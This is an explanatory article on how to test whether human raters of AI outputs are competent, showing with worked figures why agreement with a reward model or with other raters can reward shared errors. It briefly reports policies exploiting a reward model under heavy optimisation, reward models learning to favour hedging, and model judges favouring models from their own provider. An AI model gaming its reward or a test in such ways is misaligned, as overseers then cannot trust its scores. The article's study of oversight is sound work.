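# How to verify that human raters of AI outputs are competent without relying on their agreement with a model

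## What raters do in AI training and how they are usually approved

AI developers pay people to judge their systems' outputs. These raters compare two answers, score a single answer, or label it as harmful or harmless, and the developer uses their judgments to train or evaluate the system. The best-known training method that uses such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects raters' preferences between answers, trains a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences, and then trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In published accounts, most raters are contractors from sites such as Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or from labelling firms such as Scale AI.

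Developers who rely on raters' verdicts need competent raters, meaning people who can judge the given kind of task correctly. They usually check competence by measuring agreement, which is how often a rater's verdict matches that of a researcher, another rater or a model. Agreement is easy to measure, but two judges also agree when they make the same mistake, so it doesn't establish that either is competent.

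### From one comparison to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface that Anthropic's raters used for an early chat assistant. A rater types a request, gets two answers, picks the one she finds more helpful and honest, and marks how strongly she prefers it. Anthropic discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. The resulting dataset records only which answer the rater preferred, not whether she looked anything up or guessed.

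OpenAI used a more efficient format for its InstructGPT models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had each rater rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and if the rater wrongly ranks a false answer first, it is recorded as the better answer in eight of them.

The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. For each pair, training minimises

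$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one she rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Each step pushes the score of the chosen answer up and the other one down. If she chose wrongly, the push has the same form, and it goes the wrong way.

What this does over many comparisons depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose raters see many similar pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and pick the correct one a fraction $p$ of the time. The loss is smallest when the correct answer's score exceeds the other's by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p=0.8$ that gap is about 1.39: occasional slips have weakened the signal, but the correct answer still wins. With $p=0.3$, because most raters lack the knowledge to see the fault, the gap is about −0.85 and the reward model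 scores the incorrect answer higher. (This is idealised. A real reward model has limited capacity and has to generalise across pairs that are not alike.)

In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This training can therefore teach the assistant to exploit any fault in the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in this way. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

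Rater errors are hard to trace in finished models, though some cases are suggestive. Bai and colleagues found that their raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which one click would have revealed. Their reward model also strongly favoured a fluent but wrong explanation of US presidential elections over an answer that admitted ignorance. The explanation said that there were 270 electors and that a candidate needed 250 to win (the real figures are 538 and 270). However, Anthropic's researchers had written that explanation by hand and thought its unfamiliar style might explain the failure, so nobody can attribute it to a particular rater.

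InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that raters rewarded hedging instead and that the reward model learned to do the same.

Few checks would catch such an error. Both OpenAI projects usually collected one verdict per comparison, to save money or time, so for most mistakes there was no second rater who could disagree. The InstructGPT contractors also did the main evaluations of the finished model. A belief they shared could therefore shape the training data and then raise the score of the model trained on it.

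### Competence, care, honesty and taste

A rater can get a comparison right without any knowledge of the subject, or wrong for reasons other than a lack of it. Care is the effort she puts into each item, honesty is giving a truthful account of what she did and what she knows, and taste is a sense of what readers will find clear and pleasant. We could give the election pair to four people who each have only one of these qualities: knowledge, care, honesty or taste.

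A rater can have competence, care, honesty or taste without having the other three. A retired civics teacher is competent enough to catch the wrong number of electors in an answer if he reads that far, but he skims, bills for hours he did not work, and can't tell good prose from bad. A careful rater spends ten minutes reading both answers twice, but she doesn't know how many electors there are, has invented a politics degree for her profile, and likes padded writing. An honest rater writes "I don't know this subject" in the comment box when that is true, but he rushes, knows no civics, and judges prose badly. A copywriter with good taste sees correctly which answer reads better, but she only glances at the pair and falsely claims to have checked the facts.

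Diligent raters who lack the expertise for a task are hard for anyone running a project to detect. Their timings look good and they will pass any attention check, but they will very likely choose a fluent wrong answer. Asking raters to skip tasks beyond their expertise relies on their being honest and knowing their limits. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, and found that some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

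### Agreement, consistency, accuracy and ground truth

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) takes its vocabulary from measurement theory in the social sciences. Ground truth is the true value of what a label is meant to capture, and it may be unknown or disputed for a given item. Accuracy is the share of a rater's verdicts that match ground truth. Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Consistency is the share of items on which one rater gives the same verdict again at a later date. People rarely measure consistency. The paper cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found 56 papers reporting it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

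Agreement, consistency and accuracy don't guarantee one another, except that two fully accurate raters must agree. If a rater and all her colleagues wrongly believe there are 270 electors, they may mark the election answer as correct every month for a year, which would make them consistent and in agreement but inaccurate.

Raw agreement also flatters raters when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers as sound or faulty, with these invented counts:

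| | B says sound | B says faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says sound** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A says faulty** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, so observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.90. Now suppose that each rater kept the same habits, passing 90% of answers, but that their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Both would say "sound" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both "faulty" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which gives an expected agreement $p_e$ of 0.82. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

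$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 81, 9, 9 and 1 in the four cells, the raters would still agree on 82% of answers, but kappa would be 0.

When raters choose between two answers and each picks the left and the right one about equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa reduces to $2p_o-1$. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26. Harvey and colleagues point to 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent, but to no settled threshold for an acceptable score on any of them. Kappa also doesn't depend on whether the 100 answers were actually good, so it would still be 0.44 if fifteen of the 85 answers that both raters passed were faulty.

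### How projects have approved their raters

OpenAI's early work shows how agreement with researchers became the entry test for raters. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI handled quality control and sometimes checked raters against a small set of the researchers' own labels. The researchers later estimated that they agreed with the raters 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries. Raters chose among several samples, so agreement by chance would have been well below 50%. The raters thought the trained model's summaries were good, but the researchers found them fairly poor.

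To prevent a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. New raters then went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some items, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who met minimums for speed and agreement with them, and later dismissed the lowest performers. On one subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time.

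Stiennon and colleagues call a rater's agreement with the researchers "labeler accuracy". The term is partly fair, because they define the task as producing summaries that are good by the researchers' own judgement. It is less fair when a summary makes a claim that can be checked against the post. Researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons but on about 95% of those they had discussed, so a high rate can come from discussion as well as from insight. After the entry test, leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model.

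For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and their screen had four parts:

- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on)
- agreement with the researchers on how to rank several answers by overall quality
- the researchers' marks, out of 7, for the candidate's own replies to sensitive prompts
- the candidate's own statement of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech

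The soft cutoffs were 75% for the two agreement tests and 6 out of 7 for the writing, and the final choice was subjective. Every part of the screen relied on the researchers' or the candidate's opinion, and none checked a judgment against an independent fact. Raters who passed agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This was not a controlled trial, but it gives no evidence that the screen made raters agree more, let alone judge more accurately.

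*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers, used a stricter standard. Its 70 full-time raters had to score at least 90% on a test graded against the research team's answers, and the team accepted a batch of work only if agreement reached 90%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. Part of the improvement came when the researchers changed their own overly simple idea of what makes an answer harmful, which raised agreement by about 15%.

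Bai and colleagues instead judged raters on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They began with US workers who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification and assessed the roughly 20 who produced about 80% of the data. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. In the terms above, this tests something close to taste, in the hope that competence comes with it. When the researchers later compared labels on about 320 examples, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, though they suspected that the sample was poor. They also did not expect raters to do much fact-checking.

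Agreement among raters is also used as a check, more often on the item than on the person. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool and used agreement on those questions as a crude measure of quality. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EGONORMIA*, screened 350 people for a benchmark of everyday social norms and passed 33%. They then kept an item only if two of the raters agreed on the best action in the video. Agreement is easier to defend as a check there because a social norm is largely what people agree on.

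Published papers describe approval by a senior reviewer less often. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often commented in detail on the first rater's work and the first could reply, but the two were peers. Eight of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 said they read some of the labels themselves to see whether the labels passed the "sniff test", but these researchers did not write up the results.

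A project can also score raters against a reward model or a chatbot acting as judge, as it would against a researcher, and drop those who fall short. A reward model is an odd standard for this because it is trained to predict raters' judgments, so a rater's agreement with it partly measures how typical she is of the people whose ratings trained it. As expected, Bai and colleagues found that their reward model matched the raters better than the researchers did.

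*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, used agreement with human raters as evidence that a model was reliable. The researchers had 468 online workers assess 900 answers and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that also handles scores. OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 against the average human score, while individual workers averaged 0.32 against the mean of the other workers. The researchers reviewed the disagreements, tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked domain knowledge or time. They may be right, but a consistent judge will track an average more closely than one hurried person can, whether or not the average is correct.

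These recent examples come from academic projects, and they do not settle what the large developers now ask of their own raters.

### How agreement comes to stand in for truth

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams. They describe how teams gradually come to use agreement in place of truth, even though hardly anyone in this work believes the two are the same. Raters are needed because the true answer isn't available for every item, so a team can check accuracy on a subset at best. But it can measure agreement on any labelling task as soon as two people have labelled the same item. The team then takes the majority verdict as the label, and whoever uses the data next treats that label as the truth.

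Several of the interviewed researchers said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but they felt they had to report it for others to accept their data. One spoke of "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Another had been coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and her team enlarged the stretch of text that counted as one unit because this would raise agreement. As a result, they could no longer count how often a lawyer repeated the same insinuation, although she thought that repetition mattered to listeners. Ten interviews with researchers in North America can't show how common such compromises are.

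The same study sorts the causes of bad labels into five kinds: raters who did not follow the instructions, ambiguous instructions, items that lacked necessary information, questions that depend on personal values, and raters from the wrong population. A careful rater who follows every instruction but does not know how many electors there are fits, at best, under the last kind, and only if the team had asked for raters with that knowledge.

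## Why agreement with a model or with other raters does not show competence

Testing raters against a model is circular if the model learned from raters. Take again the false belief that there are 270 US presidential electors. The circle runs like this:

1. Most of the first raters hold the false belief, and the reward model learns it from their verdicts.
2. The developer tests new raters against the reward model. On these items, people who hold the belief match it, and people who know the real number do not.
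3. The developer keeps the raters who match best and trains the next reward model on their verdicts.

None of this requires laziness or dishonesty, and nobody ever looks up the number of electors. Somebody may investigate when one rater's mistake makes her verdict differ from the model's, but nobody has a reason to investigate a mistake the raters and the model share, because their verdicts match. The test also removes the people who could have corrected the mistake, so the next group of raters may hold the false belief more uniformly than the first.

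Scoring raters against the majority has the same problem. If seven out of ten raters share a false belief, the three who know better will look like the worst raters.

Ordinary software can introduce this circularity without anyone planning it. Cleanlab's tutorial *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* shows how to use one line of code to combine raters' labels with a trained classifier's predictions into a consensus label for each item. If the classifier learned from the same raters, its predictions carry the mistakes they share into the consensus.

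### What shared errors do to an agreement rate

Suppose each item has one correct and one incorrect verdict. If the rater and the model are both wrong, they have given the same wrong verdict, so they agree. They differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. Write $e_R$ for the rater's error rate, $e_M$ for the model's, and $s$ for the share of items on which both are wrong. The rater alone is wrong on $e_R-s$ of the items and the model alone on $e_M-s$, so

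$$P(\text{rater differs from model})=(e_R-s)+(e_M-s)=e_R+e_M-2s.$$

Chen and Le (2026) prove this identity in *Suggested Is Not Superseded* and call it elementary. It fails with three or more possible verdicts, because two judges can then be wrong in different ways. The $-2s$ term is a problem because it means that every shared error raises the agreement rate.

Here is an invented case with 100 items and a model that errs on 20 of them:

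| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's errors | 10 | 21 |
| Errors shared with the model | 2 | 18 |
| Items on which rater and model differ | 10 + 20 − 4 = 26 | 21 + 20 − 36 = 5 |
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 79% |

A developer who selects by agreement keeps B and drops A, although B makes twice as many errors as A and one more than the model. The loss is larger than it appears from accuracy alone, because A gives the correct verdict on 18 of the 20 items the model gets wrong, and B on only two. Without A, the developer has almost no one whose verdicts could improve the next model.

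Agreement with the model exceeds a rater's accuracy by $2s-e_M$, so it overstates the accuracy of a rater who shares more than half of the model's errors and understates it for one who shares less than half. Here it understates A's accuracy by 16 points and overstates B's by 16.

There is a reasonable case for the agreement test if raters like B are unusual. Had B's 21 errors been independent of the model's, about four would have been on items the model also got wrong, and B would have agreed with the model on about 67% of items. A, the more accurate rater, would then have scored higher. More generally, if raters' errors are independent of the model's and the model does better than chance, more accurate raters agree with it more often. Independence is a fair assumption for misclicks and lapses of attention, but a poor one for ignorance, because people pick up the same false beliefs from the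 same sources and models learn from what those people write.

### How often errors coincide

Most of the direct evidence on shared errors comes from models judging models, where researchers can score every judge against an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) took many models' test results from HELM, a public benchmark collection, used each model in turn as the judge, and compared the judged accuracy of the others with their true accuracy. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Raters A and B follow the same pattern. Some judges also gave models from their own provider a marked advantage.

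Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges labelled 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

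$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18$$

The panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. In about half of the 51 unanimous errors, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction". Some of the 51 could be mistakes in the answer key, though that would hardly close the gap. The likely causes, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), are the training text, model families and later training methods that model judges share.

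An answer key can also contain the same errors as the system it is used to grade, and those errors then go uncounted. Chen and Le tested systems that decide whether an AI assistant should delete a stored fact about its user, and they took most of their reference answers from the majority vote of three model annotators. Two of the three came from the same model family as one of the tested systems. On 27 items that a person had also labelled, this system differed from the person on 10 and the majority differed from the person on 11, with seven items in common. The system and the majority therefore disagreed with each other on 3 + 4 = 7 items, so the system appeared to make 7 errors when graded against the majority, instead of 10.

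That illustrates the identity well but is weak evidence about who was wrong. The person spent a median of six seconds on each item, and their delete-or-keep labels all matched those a GPT-6 Astra agent had filled in earlier. Chen and Le call the analysis exploratory and say that only an annotator independent of both model families could settle which side made the seven errors.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that a reward model and a chatbot also tended to disagree with human raters on the same comparisons. They used 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had published from its helpfulness and harmlessness work, and a small open-source reward model trained partly on them. The reward model scored the answer that the human had rejected above the chosen one in 26% of pairs. They then had GPT-4 Turbo label the same answers. It agreed with the human 86% of the time where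 the reward model had matched the human both before and after training on this dataset, but only 34% of the time where the reward model had gone against the human both times.

The two separately trained models tended to differ from the human on the same items. The humans may have been wrong on those items, and Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to noise and ambiguity in the dataset, but the two models may also share a mistake. Their agreement is consistent with both explanations, so a developer who drops a rater because two models contradict her has weaker evidence than it seems.

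### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians have a well-known method for estimating accuracy from agreement without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for medicine, where several clinicians record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true value. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdict on each item. It estimates each observer's error rate from how often they depart from those answers, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to observers with low estimated error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

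It seems odd that this could work at all, but a simplified case with three raters shows where the information comes from. Suppose that each rater $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whichever verdict is correct, and that their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $P_{ij}=a_ia_j+(1-a_i)(1-a_j)$, which rearranges to

$$2P_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

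Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. The solution for rater 1 is

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2P_{12}-1)(2P_{13}-1)}{2P_{23}-1}.$$

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so one also has to assume that the raters are better than chance.)

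Dawid and Skene's full method allows raters to make some kinds of error more often than others, but it also assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. If an answer is faulty, one rater missing the fault must not make it any more or less likely that another rater missed it. A fault that only a specialist would notice breaks this assumption.

The result can be badly wrong, for example when we apply the formula to rater A, rater B and the model from the table. If A and B share two errors, about what chance would produce, then A and the model agree on 74% of items, B and the model on 95%, and A and B on 73%.

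| | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 75% | 90% |
| Rater B | 96% | 79% |
| Model | 98% | 80% |

Because B and the model agree closely, the calculation rates both as excellent and gives A a lower score for disagreeing with them. This reverses the true ranking, even though everyone appears to have been checked.

Estimates of accuracy based on agreement depend on assumptions about the annotators and the items. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) had 12 experienced annotators decide which of two story summaries was more similar to a third. Two annotators agreed on 831 of 1,237 items, or 67%. Hatzel and colleagues assumed that all annotators were equally accurate and all items equally hard, corrected for a bias towards the first story, and inferred that each annotator was right about 78% of the time. From this, they calculated that a verdict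 shared by two annotators would be right almost 92% of the time, and the released labels as a whole 89% of the time. They acknowledge that these assumptions do not fully hold and describe 89% as an upper bound.

The 78% accuracy estimate was not checked against an answer key. Without the correction for bias, the equation $a^2+(1-a)^2=0.67$ gives 79%, so nearly all of the result comes from the agreement rate and the assumption that annotators make errors independently. There are reasons to doubt that assumption. Annotators picked the first story about 58% of the time, and the organisers showed everyone the stories in the same order, so two people could agree just because both leaned towards the first story. The calculation corrects for this bias, but it can't correct for biases nobody has noticed. The organisers also kept only items on which two language models disagreed, and such items are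 more likely to be ambiguous. Two participating teams later had people relabel a few dozen of the items and found about the same level of agreement, which supports the agreement rate but doesn't show whether the labels were accurate.

Suppose two equally accurate raters agree on 66 items out of 100. One of them must be wrong on each of the other 34, and since they are equally accurate, each is wrong on 17 and right on 17. On the 66, they may be right or wrong together in any proportion:

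| Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy of each rater |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0 | 83% |
| 61 | 5 | 78% |
| 43 | 23 | 60% |
| 0 | 66 | 17% |

All four rows produce the same agreement rate. If we assume that the raters err independently and beat chance, only the row with 78% accuracy fits. An accuracy of 17% is implausible on ordinary material because it is far worse than a coin flip. But 60% requires only 23 items on which both raters accept the same fluent mistake, and a batch of answers about tax law or drug interactions could easily contain that many.

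*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that language models on a panel make independent errors, because the models share so much of their training. It therefore gives a range of possible accuracies instead of a single figure. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, had already studied how dependent errors affect such estimates in medicine.

### Golden questions chosen by a reward model

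The usual remedy is to mix items with known answers, often called golden questions, into the ordinary work and see whether the rater gets them right. This avoids circularity only if the answers were established independently of the model and the other raters.

Sometimes the answers used to test raters are themselves based on agreement. For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made a "golden set" from pairs on which all three of their student annotators agreed. Their GPT-4 judge matched this set on 84.7% of helpfulness pairs, compared with 75.4% on a separate random sample. The score may be higher because unanimous labels are more accurate or because unanimous pairs are easier, and the comparison does not show which. Zhou and colleagues also found that annotators agreed on 66% of pairs when two language models gave unstable verdicts and on 79% when the models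 were nearly always consistent. Choosing items on which models are confident therefore tends to raise agreement among raters without changing their competence.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, went on to make a model's confidence the selection rule. They describe the developer as an employer who cannot see how hard a rater works and who pays a bonus if she passes a test. A rater who understands the test can ease off until she only just passes, so adding questions sharpens the test far more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. They derive two criteria for a good golden question:

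- It should have a highly certain answer. If thoughtful people split evenly on a question, a rater's answer doesn't reveal whether she thought about it or guessed.
- It should look like the ordinary items and follow the same distribution. Otherwise she can recognise it and take care only there.

To find such questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs. Its scores for the two answers imply a probability $\hat p$ that people prefer the first, and they define certainty as

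$$c=2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

They keep the pairs with the highest $c$. To support this, they compared one reward model's predictions with the labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the predictions matched over 90% of the labels among the tenth of pairs on which the reward model was most certain. They took this as confirmation that the model "reliably recovers the true preference labels". But the labels in most of these datasets are earlier raters' verdicts, including those of the raters who worked for Bai and colleagues and for Stiennon and colleagues. The labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4. The comparison therefore counts a mistake as a success when the labels and the reward model share it.

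Their experiment used 90 people from Prolific, a site that supplies paid study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers from a safety dataset and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, these were pairs on which a reward model put the probability of its preferred answer above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that told them which answer to select, as in an ordinary attention check. Liu and colleagues then measured everyone's accuracy on the remaining seven pairs:

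| Type of golden question | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of raters who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both kinds of question separated better from worse performers, but the questions chosen by the reward model did so by a wider margin, 11.1 points against 7.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reward model's questions work better. The evidence is thin because, on seven pairs, the difference of 4.1 points is less than a third of a question per rater. The comparison is also flawed because one attention check conflicted with the general instructions. On an item about how to hurt an ex-partner through social media, the added sentence told raters to select the answer that gave advice on harassment, while the general instructions told them to select the safer answer. A careful rater who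 put safety first would have failed this check.

In that table, Liu and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the label already in the dataset. They used only pairs on which a reward model gave the labelled answer a probability above 0.9, so earlier annotation and the reward model both supported the labels on all seven pairs. If both were wrong about a pair, it stayed in the test, and any rater who judged it correctly was marked wrong. If only the label was wrong, the pair was excluded. The accuracy of 92.2% is therefore a high rate of agreement with labels that were selected because a reward model agreed with them.

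The items also required little knowledge. One was a question about how to smuggle weapons across a border. The first answer suggested hiding them in a car exhaust, and the second advised against smuggling but told travellers to pack any weapons in their carry-on bags. Anyone who reads both can see which is meant to be safer, and a rater who knows that airlines forbid weapons in the cabin gets no credit for spotting the bad advice.

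Liu and colleagues set out to measure care. They estimate a rater's "commitment level", their theory concerns effort and pay, and they acknowledge that language tasks usually have no clearly correct label. Easy questions are a sensible way to catch people who don't read the answers, and it matters little that a model found those questions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that human experts filter the reward model's candidates before use. An expert who knows the subject, and who judges each pair before seeing the model's choice, could remove the items that the model got wrong with high confidence. But the items on which the model had low confidence never reach her, and these may include many of the questions that separate a specialist from a careful layperson.

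### Bootstrapping and counting experts

Philosophers call a pure form of this circular reasoning bootstrapping. In *Reliabilism Leveled*, Jonathan Vogel (2000) imagines a driver called Roxanne who trusts her petrol gauge without ever having measured the fuel in any other way. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to be reliable, each of Roxanne's steps seems to give her knowledge under this theory, yet she has plainly learned nothing about the gauge.

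Stewart Cohen (2002), in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, argued that the problem affects any theory that says people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. In his example, a father checks his colour vision by looking at slides and noting that each one that looks red is red. Philosophers still disagree about which step of his reasoning is wrong, but hardly any think he has tested his eyes.

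Unlike Roxanne's check, scoring raters against a model can produce a failure, as it did for A. But it cannot produce evidence against the model, because the developer records every disagreement as the rater's error. If the developer then cites the approved raters' 95% agreement as evidence that the model is accurate, the procedure becomes the same as Roxanne's, because the developer has already removed the people who would have disagreed.

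In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many others take each side. He answers that another expert's agreement matters only if she would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A guru's followers who repeat whatever he says would agree either way, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru's word alone.

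The model is right on 80 of the 100 items, so any one of its verdicts has an 80% chance of being right. Rater A agrees with the model on 74 items, and the model is right on 72 of those, so A's agreement raises the chance to 97%. Rater B agrees with the model on 95 items, and the model is right on 77 of those, so B's agreement raises the chance only to 81%. B's agreement is weak evidence that the model is right because B agrees with it on almost everything, including 18 of the 20 items the model gets wrong.

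Other philosophers think Goldman dismissed followers too quickly. David Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, replied that people who defer completely on a question may still have chosen well whom to defer to, and if so, their numbers are some evidence that the person they follow is reliable. Jennifer Lackey (2013), in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, argued that people who depend on a source can still watch for signs that it is unreliable, so their continued agreement is also some evidence of its reliability.

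Both replies have some merit, but neither makes agreement a good test of competence. The agreement of Coady's followers adds evidence only if they are good at choosing an authority, and a developer who needs to test raters cannot yet assume that they have that skill. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen (2020) describes fields in which only an expert can recognise another expert. On Lackey's view, a rater's agreement is evidence that the model has not made the errors she would have noticed. B notices two of the model's errors, so B's agreement has some value. But to find out which errors a rater would notice, the developer has to show her some, and must know independently that they are errors.

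### What agreement does show

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If each item has one correct verdict, at least one of two judges who disagree must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they differ. Two raters who differ on 34% of items have an average error rate of at least 17%, however their errors are related. Low agreement is therefore a good reason to investigate, though the raters may not be at fault. A rater who agrees with everyone else only as often as chance would predict is probably guessing or has misread the task.

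Agreement with a model also becomes more useful once someone has measured the model's accuracy on the same kind of items against independent facts. If the model's error rate is $e_M$ and the rater differs from it on a share $d$ of the items, then for two-way choices

$$|e_M-d|\;\le\; e_R\;\le\; e_M+d.$$

With $e_M=0.20$ and $d=0.26$, rater A's accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, so A's low agreement score gives almost no information about A's accuracy. Rater B, with $d=0.05$, must have an accuracy between 75% and 85%. A developer who needs raters with 90% accuracy can therefore rule out B because B agrees with the model so often.

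Human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a researcher who tests a model judge against human labels and treats them as the truth is measuring the judge's agreement with the person who wrote them. If she knows how often that person errs, she can correct for it, provided the person's errors and the model's are independent given the true answer. She can learn that error rate only from items whose answers someone has established in another way.

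## Choosing the facts against which to test a rater

An independent fact is one that somebody has established without relying on the rater under test, or on a model or person whose verdict has the same origin as hers. Suppose a specification requires a Python function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and an AI system writes one that returns "true" for every year divisible by four. The function gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2000 but the wrong one for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A rater, her colleagues and a reward model might all approve this function, but anyone can run it on 1900 and compare the result with an old calendar.

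Few tasks come with such a convenient fact, and each fact tests only part of a rater's work. The developer therefore has to decide first what the rater should be able to do.

### Stating the competence

For someone who will judge code, the statement might read: "Given a specification and two Python functions of up to 50 lines, she can tell which one meets the specification, within ten minutes and without running them, even when the fault appears only on unusual inputs." This specifies the judgment, the kind of output, the difficulty, the tools and the time. Changing any of them calls for a different test. If raters can run code in the real job, a test that forbids it will fail people who would do the job well. A perfect score on a test whose faults all appear on ordinary inputs is no evidence that the rater would catch a fault that appears only on an unusual input, such as the year 1900.

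Harvey and colleagues take the same order from measurement theory, in which researchers explicitly define a concept before they choose how to measure it. "Good at judging code" is so vague that almost any test would seem to fit.

The kind of output a rater is tested on usually has to be narrower than their job title suggests. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check claims in long research reports written by AI systems. In their pilot, annotators who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models were often slower and made more errors on reports about retrieval, where a model looks up documents before answering, although both topics belong to the same field. For the main study, they recruited PhD students, had them verify reports on questions from their own published research, and let them choose the three reports they felt surest about.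 They hid claims with known answers among the ordinary ones, and the students still judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

### What each kind of fact can test

Calculations are the easiest facts to establish. At 5% compound interest, £1,000 grows to £1,157.63 in three years, so a fluent answer that gives £1,150 is wrong because it is based on simple interest. An item like this tests whether the rater can find a wrong step. Harder mathematics can be checked with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, though translating a proof into the program's language can take an expert a long time. Neither check shows whether the answer addresses the right problem. The account in the question may actually pay simple interest, and a verified proof may establish a slightly different statement from the one asked about.

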